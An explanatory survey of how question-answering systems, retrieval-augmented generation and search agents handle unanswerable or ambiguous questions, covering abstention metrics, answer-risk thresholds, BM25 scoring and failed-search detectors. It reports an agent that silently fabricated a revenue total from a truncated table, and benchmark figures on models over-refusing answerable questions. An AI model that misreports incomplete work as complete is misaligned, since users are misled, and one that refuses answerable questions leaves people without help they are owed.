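# How question-answering systems behave when no good answer exists, and how they infer what the user wants

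## What it means for a question to have no good answer

A question-answering system is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, or material in which the user can find one. The first such programs date from around 1960. One of them, BASEBALL, used a small database to answer questions about a year of American major-league games. The field now includes web search engines, database interfaces, chatbots and AI agents that search on a user's behalf. Most research on these systems measures how often they answer correctly. A smaller body of work, much of it recent, examines how they handle questions they cannot answer well.

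*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a large set of tests for language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to write replies. It gives the example "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has left out. A 10-kilogram dog would need 50 milligrams and a 30-kilogram dog 150, so any single figure is a guess. More knowledge of veterinary medicine would not help, but if the owner supplied the weight, a model could calculate the dose by multiplying.

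An unanswerable question, then, has no correct definite answer given the evidence available to the system. A program with access to the clinic's records, including the dog's weight, could answer the owner's question as worded, but a chatbot given only the question could not.

### Four kinds of system

A web search engine compares the user's words with an index of pages, scores each page for relevance and lists the pages from the highest score down. The user then judges whether any of them answers the question. The ranking is relative, so some page comes first even when no page in the index has an answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) describes how search tools in general return their top few passages whether or not the index holds an answer, with results that look the same in both cases.

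A database question-answering system translates the question into a formal query, usually in SQL, the standard language for querying tables, and the database returns exactly the rows that match. The running example in *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) is a university database with tables for students, teachers, courses and enrolments. When a user asks for something the tables do not record, a useful reply explains what is missing. According to *ABISS*, most current systems write a query anyway, and the query may name tables that do not exist or rest on an arbitrary assumption.

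In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection, such as a company's manuals, and gives the best-matching passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes the traditional form as retrieving once and generating once. If the search finds nothing useful, the system does not search again, and the model has to write something with whatever passages it received.

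A search agent can make that second attempt because it is a language model that calls a search tool, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. It can therefore recover from a badly worded query, but it can also stop searching too early or too late. It still depends on the search tool, so passages that the tool wrongly ranks as relevant can become the agent's evidence.

Language models can also answer from what they learned in training, without searching. Retrieval-augmented systems and search agents keep this ability, which makes it harder to determine which questions they can answer.

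### Why a good answer may be missing

In the simplest case, the source being searched does not contain the information. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 questions that two datasets had labelled unanswerable. One asked when the second season of the television series *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The dataset had paired it with the Wikipedia article on that season, which does not give the date. Another source would have supplied it (September 11, 2018). Databases have similar gaps. One university database has no table of administrative staff, so no query can list them. Less obviously, it holds both teachers and courses but does not record who teaches what, so a request for the professors of a given course also fails.

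Systems that also have a memory can answer questions that their document collection doesn't cover, and they are sometimes right. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial retrieval-augmented products, including one made by their own employer, on 18 questions whose answers were missing from the collection. Over three rounds, or 54 trials, Google's product answered 53 times, and 33 of those answers were factually correct. Do Rosario and colleagues still scored all 53 as violations, reasoning that a customer who buys such a product expects answers from the documents or none. For a user who just wants the fact, the 33 correct answers look like a benefit. These judgements differ on what evidence the system may use, so test designers have to specify that evidence before they can call a question unanswerable.

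Some questions have answers that nobody knows. Kirichenko and colleagues include the question of which country will host the 2050 Olympics. They place a question in this group if it would remain unanswerable even with further details, unlike the question about the dog's dose.

Other questions had a good answer that has since changed. A language model's knowledge stops when its training data ends, so its answer about the current audience score of a television series may be out of date. Kirichenko and colleagues treat a question as stale if the correct answer has changed since the model's cut-off. A new search usually fixes this if the search index is up to date.

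A question can also rest on a false presupposition, which is an untrue assumption. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* includes the example "What Harry Potter movie came out in 2008". No Harry Potter movie came out that year; the fifth appeared in 2007 and the sixth in 2009. Similarly, formal rules can make a request impossible to fulfill, such as a request for the inverse of a matrix that has none. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) puts such requests in a separate category because one can tell from the rules alone that no answer exists, without checking facts about the world.

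Other questions lack information needed to answer them. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish two groups. In one, the situation lacks a detail. For example, a college counsellor advises Betty and James, and the question is which of them wants to study science or engineering, but the text doesn't include this information. In the other group, the user's intent is unclear. "When is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?" is about college basketball, but it is clear only to someone who knows which team "we" means.

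The last kind of question is a matter of opinion, such as who is the most innovative living inventor. There is plenty of evidence, but the answer depends on what the person asking values.

For databases, Sullutrone and colleagues make part of this exact. Let D be the database, K any background knowledge supplied with it, and S the set of all valid queries on D that differ in meaning, where two queries differ in meaning if some possible contents of the database would make them return different results. A function f(q, D, K) picks out of S the queries that correctly answer the question q. Three cases follow:

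- If f(q, D, K) contains exactly one query, the system can run it.
- If it is empty, the question is unanswerable.
- If it contains two or more queries, the question is ambiguous.

"List recent courses" is ambiguous because "recent" could mean the last month, semester or year, and each reading gives a different query. "List the students in my department" is also ambiguous, with one candidate query for each department. A request for letter grades from A to F is unanswerable if neither D nor K contains the conversion from numbers to letters.

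The last two examples show how much the line between ambiguous and unanswerable questions depends on who is taking part in the conversation. Sullutrone and colleagues count the department as an ambiguity because the user can supply it in the next message. They count the grading scale as unanswerable because it is an objective rule that the system should have known already, but a user who knew the scale could supply that too. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that their categories overlap and do not cover everything. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, add three more categories: nonsense, requests for a format that the system cannot produce (a photograph from a text-only program), and requests that would be unsafe to fulfil. *AbstentionBench* leaves out unsafe requests, where the obstacle is a policy and a good answer may exist.

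### What a system can do instead of answering

Distinguishing these reasons matters because they call for different replies. Besides giving a definite answer, a system can reply in four ways. It can give a partial answer that covers what the evidence supports and marks what it does not. For the dog's owner, that would be to multiply the weight in kilograms by five, which is arguably the best reply available. It can correct the premise by pointing out that no Harry Potter film came out in 2008. It can ask the user a clarifying question to get a missing detail or settle which meaning the user intends, or it can abstain.

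Abstention is a response that withholds a definite answer, for example by stating that the system does not know or that it cannot answer the question as put. Studies differ in what they count as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues use a broad definition that includes clarifying questions, corrected premises and partial answers with clear caveats. Peng and colleagues count requests for clarification separately from rejections, and also measure whether the reply was acceptable for the kind of question. For an underspecified request, they accept a refusal, a clarifying question or a balanced reply that considers several perspectives, but for a request in an unsupported format, they accept only a statement that the system cannot handle it. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, treats abstention as a scale from 0 (the system returns its answer) to 1 (it withholds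 everything). Replies that say the system does not know and then offer a tentative answer fall in between. Abstention rates are therefore hard to compare directly across studies that use different definitions.

A system can also fabricate, which means stating as fact something that neither the evidence nor reliable knowledge supports. Fabrication is often the last step of a silent failure, one that the output does not reveal and that the user or the next component therefore takes for a success. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately caused such failures by breaking the tools that AI agents rely on. In one case, a truncated read returned half of the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported a total revenue of 32,000.00 "across all rows", with no sign that any were missing, when the true total was $48,750.

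Systems that rely on a tool's output are much more likely to react to a failure when it is visible. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials with six language models acting as agents. The agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, and in 58.8% when it returned a well-formed but wrong value. They also reported nonexistent problems at a baseline rate of 26.8%, so the second figure is less reassuring than it looks.

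The opposite mistake is false refusal, in which the system abstains on a question it could have answered correctly. The user can see that the system didn't answer and can look elsewhere, but a system that does this often is not much use.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

A system can answer when it should abstain, or abstain when it should answer. Researchers need measures that capture both mistakes, and three are standard. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. Abstention recall is the share of questions warranting abstention on which the system abstains. Abstention precision is the share of the system's abstentions that are warranted.

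Suppose two systems receive the same 100 questions, of which 60 are answerable and 40 are not. System A abstains on 10 of the unanswerable questions and answers the other 30, necessarily incorrectly. It attempts all 60 answerable questions and gets 50 right. System B is more cautious, abstaining on 30 of the unanswerable questions but also on 12 of the answerable ones. It correctly answers 44 of the 48 answerable questions it attempts.

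| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 10 + 30 = 40 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 30 + 12 = 42 |
| Coverage | 90/100 = 90% | 58/100 = 58% |
| Abstention recall | 10/40 = 25% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Abstention precision | 10/10 = 100% | 30/42 = 71% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 50/90 = 56% | 44/58 = 76% |

No single row is enough to judge which system is better. System A never abstains without cause, but only slightly more than half of the answers it gives are right. A system that abstained on every question would have 100% recall but zero coverage.

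These measures also depend on when we think a system should abstain. The calculation above assumes that it should do so only on unanswerable questions. But a system would also do better to abstain on an answerable question that it is about to get wrong, and the recall formula in Wen and colleagues therefore adds wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator. On that formula, A's recall falls to 10/50, or 20%, and B's to 30/44, or 68%. Similarly, B's 12 abstentions on answerable questions are false refusals in the strict sense only if B would have answered correctly, and the counts do not show how many of the 12 meet that condition.

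Precision also depends heavily on the share of questions that are unanswerable. This share is often large in test sets but may be smaller in everyday use. If 40 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, instead of 40 of 100, and B abstained at the same rates as before, it would abstain on 30 of the unanswerable questions and 192 of the 960 answerable ones. Its abstention precision would drop from 71% to 14% (30/222).

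### When an answer is worth the risk

Choosing between A and B requires a view on how bad a wrong answer is. The usual way to express this is a score: 1 point for a correct answer, minus c points for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. If it answers, it gains 1 with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

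p − c(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0. Answering is therefore the better choice when p − c(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + c) > c, and so to

p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 0 the threshold is zero, and any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. With c = 1 the system should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. Do Rosario and colleagues set the penalty at 4 in their tests, which puts the threshold at 0.8. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts instead from the confidence t that an answer should require, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Putting c = t/(1 − t) into the rule gives back t, so the two versions are equivalent. Some school exams have long used this kind of scoring. On a five-option test with a quarter-point penalty, the threshold is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, which is also the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing gains nothing on average.

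Choosing c means judging how much harm a wrong answer could do, which is not a technical question. A wrong dose of prednisone can do harm that a wrong film title cannot. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts that the penalty would ideally match the real harm, but calls this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. It proposes stating a threshold in the instructions, even a fairly arbitrary one, so that the system at least has explicit terms for answering.

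For the two systems above, the totals are 50 − 40c for A and 44 − 14c for B. With no penalty for wrong answers, A scores higher, by 50 to 44. When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, B scores higher, by 30 to 10. B overtakes A at c = 6/26, or about 0.23, so even a small penalty favours B. This threshold also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. With 40 unanswerable questions in 1,000 and the same rates of behaviour, A scores 800 − 190c and B scores 704 − 74c, so B scores higher only when c exceeds about 0.83. A cautious system is therefore most useful where unanswerable questions are common or mistakes are serious.

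At c = 4, on the original 100 questions, A scores −110 and B scores −12. A program that abstained every time would score higher than both. A system that follows the rule with accurate probabilities would do worse than that program only by bad luck, since it answers only when the expected gain is positive. So even B answers too often when errors are penalized this heavily. To follow the rule, a system needs a usable estimate of p.

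The rule also assumes that abstaining is worth zero points. If it is worth s points instead, the system should answer only when p > (c + s)/(1 + c). A bare "I don't know" may annoy the user or delay a decision, which makes s negative and lowers the threshold for answering. With c = 4 and s = −0.5, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7. A clarifying question that will probably lead to the right answer has a high s. If asking for the dog's weight is worth 0.9 of a correct answer, and c is still 4, the system should name a dose straight away only if it is more than 98% sure.

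## How a system can detect that its search found nothing useful

To apply the rule p > c/(1 + c), a system that searches has to estimate p for its answer, and that estimate depends heavily on whether the search found anything useful. A search engine ranks passages relative to one another, so even the top-ranked passage may be useless.

### Why a ranked search returns results even when none fits

BM25 (the letters stand for "best matching") is a widely used formula for scoring passages in keyword search. It gives a passage points for each question word that it contains. In the version that Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) set out in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, a word adds

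tf / (k₁(1 − b + b·L) + tf) × log((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

to the passage's score. Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length divided by the average length, N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The first factor grows with each repetition but never reaches 1, so repeating a word many times adds little. The second factor is larger for rarer words. The settings k₁ and b, often 1.2 and 0.75, control how quickly repetition stops counting and how strongly the formula marks down long passages.

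Suppose a user asks "Who founded the Riverside chess club?" and the collection has 1,000 passages. "Founded" occurs in 100 of them, "club" in 50, "chess" in 20 and "Riverside" in 10. The search ignores "who" and "the". With k₁ = 1.2, and treating the three passages below as average in length, the scores are:

| Passage | founded | Riverside | chess | club | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Riverside chess club meets on Tuesdays. The club lends out chess sets. | 0 | 2.07 | 2.42 | 1.83 | 6.32 |
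| Tomas Lind founded the Riverside swimming club. | 1.00 | 2.07 | 0 | 1.33 | 4.40 |
| Ana Petrov started the Riverside chess society in 1962. | 0 | 2.07 | 1.76 | 0 | 3.82 |

Only the Petrov passage contains the answer, and it ranks last because it uses the words "started" and "society". A system that gives a language model the top two passages (top-k retrieval with k = 2) supplies the founder of the wrong club and leaves out the right one. Deleting the Petrov passage removes the answer but raises the top score slightly, from 6.32 to 6.39, because "Riverside" and "chess" become rarer.

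A fixed minimum score would not solve the problem. Scores cannot exceed 13.54 on the chess club question or 3.87 on the one-word query "chess". A minimum of 5 would let the Tuesday passage through but reject every result for the shorter query. Elastic's *Practical Scoring Function*, a documentation page for a widely used search engine, tells developers not to compare scores from different queries, because a score serves only to sort the results of one query.

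The derivation of BM25 shows what is missing. Robertson and Zaragoza start from the odds that a document d is relevant to a query q, and split them in two:

P(rel | d, q) / P(not rel | d, q) = [P(d | rel, q) / P(d | not rel, q)] × [P(rel | q) / P(not rel | q)]

The last bracket is the odds that a document is relevant to this query before anyone looks at the document itself. These odds are close to zero when the collection has almost nothing on the subject. The derivation drops them because they are the same for every document and so cannot affect the order. Robertson and Zaragoza note that they would be very difficult to estimate, and that a system needing actual probabilities of relevance would have to modify the model considerably.

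Many newer systems search by meaning instead of by shared words. A neural network turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. BM25 returns nothing when no passage shares a word with the question, but this kind of search always finds a closest passage, even when none is relevant.

### Statistics of the score list

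The detectors that need the least computation do arithmetic on scores the search has already produced. They come from query performance prediction, a field concerned with estimating how good a ranked list is without knowing which results are right. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) describes several of these measures. One, WIG, averages the scores of the top k passages and subtracts the score the whole collection would get as a single document, which stands in for an irrelevant document. Another, NQC, divides the standard deviation of the top k scores by the same whole-collection score. NQC is based on the assumption that scores spread out when a search goes well. In the chess club example, the Tuesday passage scores well above the others, so a wide spread would count as a good sign there too.

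In experiments, these measures are only slightly informative. Dado and colleagues tried to predict how much the retrieved passages would improve a language model's answer, using two models, two search methods and three sets of questions. Predictors based only on the question's wording and word counts in the collection were useless. Some that used the retrieved list had limited predictive power, and models trained for the task did substantially better.

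*Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) reports a similar test on 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. It gives the rank correlation between each measure and the quality of the final answer, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. The top passage's score reached between 0.16 and 0.23, depending on the search method. NQC ranged from 0.12 down to −0.13, so the search method determined whether a wide spread was a mildly good or mildly bad sign. The best single predictor, which measures how tightly the question and passages cluster in meaning, reached 0.30. These figures probably understate how well the measures detect a failed search, because a model can answer from memory after a bad search or misread a good passage. Even so, a system that relied on only one of these measures would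 often be wrong.

A trained detector can combine many signals that a search found nothing useful. Chandradevan and colleagues built one from 14 statistics of the BM25 score list, and it added almost no delay.

### Scoring the question and passage together

Score statistics don't use the text of the passages, and a passage can be on the right subject without containing the answer. Tian and colleagues describe a question about who won the most Most Valuable Player awards in the NBA, the American basketball league. The retrieved text mentions winning "the award a record six times" but doesn't include the player's name. The language model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without the passage, but answered incorrectly when given it.

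Another kind of detector therefore uses more computation to process the question and passage together. The network described earlier, which converts them separately, is called a bi-encoder. It can process every passage in advance, but it never processes the question's words alongside the passage's. A cross-encoder takes both texts as a single input and returns one relevance score. The system has to run it again for every pair, so it usually checks only the few dozen passages ranked highest by a faster search. A third design comes from reading-comprehension software, which picks out the stretch of text most likely to be the answer. This software also scores the option that the passage contains no answer. The difference between that score and the best answer's score, called the no-answer margin, can serve as a detector.

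*Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of retrieval-augmented systems that work offline, compared the three on two standard question sets. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen answerable question as more answerable than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

| Detector | SQuAD | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
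| Bi-encoder | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| No-answer margin | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The best detector on each set was the worst on the other. The reading-comprehension model was trained on SQuAD and the cross-encoder on MS MARCO, so each did best on material similar to its training data. A company that installs a detector with a good published score still has to test it on the company's own documents and questions.

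The SQuAD figures are for unanswerable questions on subjects the collection covers, which are harder to detect than questions on other subjects. In a related experiment in *Signed but Steerable*, a language model abstained on 99% of questions outside the collection's subject matter but on only 66% of unanswerable questions within it.

### Asking a language model whether the evidence is enough

The most compute-intensive detector is a language model that reads the question and all the retrieved passages and judges whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. This judgment requires a definition of "enough". Unlike a cross-encoder that scores passages one at a time, the language model can combine facts from several passages.

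*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. A plausible answer is one of the right sort, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a system can use it on live questions. The answer may require combining facts, but each link has to be in the text. If the text states only that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is not sufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. It becomes sufficient if the text also states that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

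Two further examples deal with ambiguity. In the first, someone asks "What sport does Mia play?" and the text mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call the text sufficient because it gives an answer for whichever Mia the user means. In the second, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the text says only that Ali lives in Paris. The text is insufficient because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. If it also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France.

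The Mia case shows that a system with sufficient context may still be unable to give a single answer safely. It would have to mention both Mias or ask which one the user meant. The definition also allows the text to be wrong. A passage that gives a false birthplace is sufficient context for a question about the birthplace, which matters for the experiments on misleading evidence below.

To test whether a language model could apply the definition, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions and their passages by hand. They deliberately made the cases hard, often by including text about the right person or place that did not answer the question. They then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, to list the smaller questions that an answer would depend on, answer each from the text, and judge whether the case met the definition. The model agreed with the human labels in 93% of cases when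 its instructions included one worked example, and in 87% when they did not. With only 115 cases, its true accuracy on such material with the example could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. A simple program that checked whether the known correct answer appeared in the text reached 81%, but a live system cannot use this check because it does not have the correct answer.

*Your Retriever Already Knows* (2026) studied predictors based on the shape of the score list and also tested a language model that rated the retrieved material from 0 to 100. On 200 queries, the model's ratings predicted whether the top ten results included a relevant one with an AUROC of 0.884. Asking the model to reason step by step before rating lowered the AUROC to 0.820. Part of the drop came from 46 replies that the software could not interpret as a rating and scored as 0.5. Without those replies, the AUROC was 0.867.

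A judge of this kind can also guide further searching. In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026), a language model labels each document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant, then decides whether the evidence collected so far is enough. If not, it lists what is missing or contradictory and rewrites the query accordingly. The system abstains if important parts of the question still lack support after a fixed number of rounds. The paper's measures compare the system's answers with known correct ones, so they do not show whether it abstains at the right times.

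### Catching failures without blocking good answers

Most of these detectors produce a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold at which the system treats a search as failed. A more sensitive setting catches more failures but also makes the system refuse more questions it could have answered.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 searches find nothing useful. At a cautious setting, the detector catches 50 of these failures and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 successful searches (5%). At a sensitive setting, it catches 80 failures and wrongly flags 180 successes (20%). Assume that the system declines to answer when a search is flagged, and otherwise answers correctly after a successful search and wrongly after a failed one. Moving to the sensitive setting then prevents 30 more wrong answers but loses 135 more right ones. This is worthwhile only if c, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the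 benefit of a right one, is above 4.5.

Researchers choose the setting in different ways. Chandradevan and colleagues adjusted theirs so that no more than 5% of answerable cases in a calibration set would trigger a false refusal. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) scores a question and its passage by the language model's internal activity, and picks the setting with the smallest √((1 − r)² + f²), where r is the share of failures that the detector catches and f is the share of successes that it wrongly flags. This quantity is the distance from a perfect detector. It is 0.50 and 0.28 for the two settings above, so the rule would choose the sensitive one. With c = 1, that choice would be a serious mistake. The rule ignores how rare failed searches are and how much harm a wrong answer does, so it is better suited to comparing detectors than to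 running a service.

### When models answer correctly without enough evidence

A language model that can recognise insufficient context nine times out of ten could abstain whenever it does so. Joren and colleagues examined how models responded to good and bad evidence, and found reasons both for and against this policy. They tested models from 2024, so the figures are out of date.

Retrieved passages made the models more willing to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without any passages and on 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while for GPT-4o it barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this fall was justified, because the passages made many questions answerable. But on the cases hand-labelled as having insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly 40.4% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.5% and GPT-4o 15.4%. Joren and colleagues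 suggest that any related text may raise a model's confidence, whether or not it contains the answer.

The same models often answered correctly despite insufficient context. On the larger question sets, where Gemini did the labelling, the leading models did so for 35% to 62% of questions. Joren and colleagues found several explanations. Often the model had already learned the answer in training. Some questions were yes-or-no, so a guess had an even chance of being right. Sometimes the passages supplied one step and the model supplied another from its training. For example, one question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages said that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. In other cases the labelling was wrong.

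A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose all of these right answers. Whether it would still score better overall depends on c and on the questions. On Musique, whose questions each require several facts, GPT-4o was right 61.4% of the time when the context was insufficient. Even if all its other replies had been wrong answers, letting it answer would have scored better than blanket abstention for any c below about 1.6. On the hand-labelled cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right only 9.6% of the time and wrong 40.4% of the time, so blanket abstention would have scored better for any c above about 0.24. The case against blanket abstention is therefore strong for well-known facts and easy guesses, but much weaker for hard questions whose answers the model does not know.

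Joren and colleagues propose using the verdict on the context as one of two signals. The other is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. They feed both into a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating a probability from several inputs. It can be written as

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·s + d·r))

where s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, r is the model's own estimate, and the regression learns a, b and d from past answers. The system answers if the result is above a chosen threshold. With invented weights of a = −3, b = 1.5 and d = 5, and a threshold of 0.5, the system would answer if r is above 0.3 when the context is sufficient, and above 0.6 when it is not. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would move these limits to about 0.58 and 0.88. Insufficient context thus makes the system harder to convince without forcing it to abstain.

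In tests, the combined signal matched or beat the model's confidence alone. At some levels of coverage on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, it raised the share of answers given that were right by more than 10 percentage points for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It made no difference for Gemma on Musique, where the regression gave the context verdict a weight of zero. Gemma got so few of those questions right that its confidence already predicted most of the errors. To save money, the tests used a smaller judge that read the passages in chunks and called the context sufficient if any single chunk was. This judge can miss an answer whose parts are in different chunks.

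### Evidence that is damaged or misleading

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built *RefusalBench* to test a wider range of defects than missing answers. They started with 200 questions that leading models could answer, and had language models alter the question or its passages in 176 different ways. The changes introduce ambiguity, contradictions, missing facts, false premises, the wrong level of detail, or requests for opinions that facts cannot settle. For example, one original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version asks about "the company", and its passage also mentions the Dutch East India Company. Each type of change comes in three strengths. A competent model should still answer after the mildest changes, so the test also detects excessive caution.

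Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models, the newest from 2025. To succeed on an unanswerable case, a model had to refuse and name the right reason. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on questions with a single passage, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% on questions with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 did best on those, at 47.4%.

These scores combine the ability to notice a problem with the passage and the ability to identify its cause. When the passage gave the wrong level of detail, the models on average named the right reason in under 8% of cases, but they answered anyway in only about 6%. They mostly noticed that something was wrong but attributed it to missing information. That is good enough for a system that only needs to know whether to answer, but not for one that has to explain the problem to the user.

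The results for missing facts are the most relevant to failed searches. When the necessary fact was missing, the models still answered an average of 11.5% of questions with a single passage and 56.9% with several documents. They answered 54.1% of the multi-document questions that they should have answered, so as a group they were about as likely to answer when the fact was missing as when the evidence was good enough. Flawed test cases may explain some of this, since a human checker rejected about 12% of a sample of the multi-document cases. But real searches usually return several documents, so the result is more worrying than the single-passage figures suggest.

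*RefusalBench* also shows that models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to refuse more questions they should have answered (correlation −0.78). GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the single-passage cases it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor longer reasoning helps. Their evidence is stronger for reasoning, since up to 4,096 extra tokens (word fragments) of thinking raised Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. The effect of size varied by model family. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but stayed below 17% in every size of Qwen 1.5.

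A search can also return a passage that answers the question clearly but incorrectly. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (August 2026), Setiawan gave three small language models, of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, the same questions with different sets of five passages. In one set, all the passages had ranked highly in the search but none contained the answer. In another, one passage had a false answer in place of the true one. For a question about who sang a particular song, for example, Anne Archer's name replaced Tami Lynn's.

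Models told to abstain if the context was insufficient answered no more than 1% of the questions when the answer was missing. When the context contained a false answer, they answered 41.6% on average (13.6% to 74.3% across models and question sets). Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. A passage that falsely names Anne Archer as the singer counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition. Even a perfect detector of sufficient context would accept it, so improving these detectors cannot solve the problem of false passages.

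Setiawan compared five ways of deciding when to abstain. Two ask the model the same question again without any passages. One then abstains if the two answers disagree, and the other abstains if a separate model finds that a passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both skip this check when the model is unsure of its memory. The middle column of the table shows how often the model abstained on questions it could answer correctly with good passages, when two of the five passages were unhelpful.

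| Method | Answered despite a false passage | Abstained on questions it could answer | Answered when all passages were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 58.2% | 2.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 8.7% | 79.3% |
| Same, with step-by-step reasoning first | 37.8% | 11.5% | 78.5% |
| Compare with the answer from memory | 13.3% | 55.7% | 33.4% |
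| Check the passages against the answer from memory | 14.0% | 51.4% | 54.7% |

The two methods that use memory catch most of the false passages but reject about half of the good answers in the middle column. The models' memory was a poor standard of comparison because, without passages, they answered only 12% of the altered questions correctly. A disagreement therefore often meant that the memory was wrong and the passage right. When memory and a false passage gave the same wrong answer, the checks missed the error.

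Comparing texts for consistency can miss small factual changes. *Signed but Steerable* tested how well a model that predicts whether one text follows from another could detect updates that quietly changed a fact. Its AUROC was 0.18, far worse than chance (0.5), because it treated a near-copy with one altered fact as agreeing with the original.

Setiawan tested small models on passages that software had altered, and larger models may do better. But misleading evidence is common outside the laboratory. Setiawan cites an earlier finding that about a quarter of the texts retrieved from the web for a question contain conflicting information. When sources conflict, a system can compare them, and Setiawan suggests that agreement across passages or a second, independent search would be a better signal than the model's memory. The experiment did not test either method, and neither would help if every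 source repeated the same mistake.

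## What AI agents do when a search or lookup comes back empty

Detecting a failed search helps only if the agent learns of it. The agent sees only the text the tool returns, not the index or the ranking. If that text looks like an ordinary result, the agent usually treats it as one, and the failure goes unnoticed.

### How a failed lookup comes to look like a success

Agents reach many online services through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each response carries a status code. Code 200 means success, but only in the sense that the server handled the request, not that it interpreted it correctly. In *SilentProbe*, for example, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four requests to a commercial service for finding people by job. The requests differed only in the spelling and format of two filters, and all four returned code 200.

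| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | (no filter) | 160,884 |

The service uses "vp" and writes size ranges with a comma. It did not recognise "vice_president", so it returned zero, as if companies of that size had no vice presidents. It ignored the range written with a hyphen, which is why the last two counts are identical. The second failure is harder to catch, because a zero might make a careful user suspicious, but 160,884 plausible records probably won't, even though most come from companies of the wrong size.

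Li and colleagues then sent 219 slightly altered requests to services from 27 vendors. Some services interpreted the altered request correctly. For the rest, the outcome depended on how the vendor had published its rules. All 111 requests produced an error when a program could check the rule, for example against a list of allowed values, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the rule appeared only in a sentence of the documentation. Nearly all the errors came from an automatic checker in front of the vendors' servers, which can enforce only machine-readable rules. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with the company that runs this checker. In their count of public API descriptions, which does not depend on the checker, only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters had any rule that a program could check.

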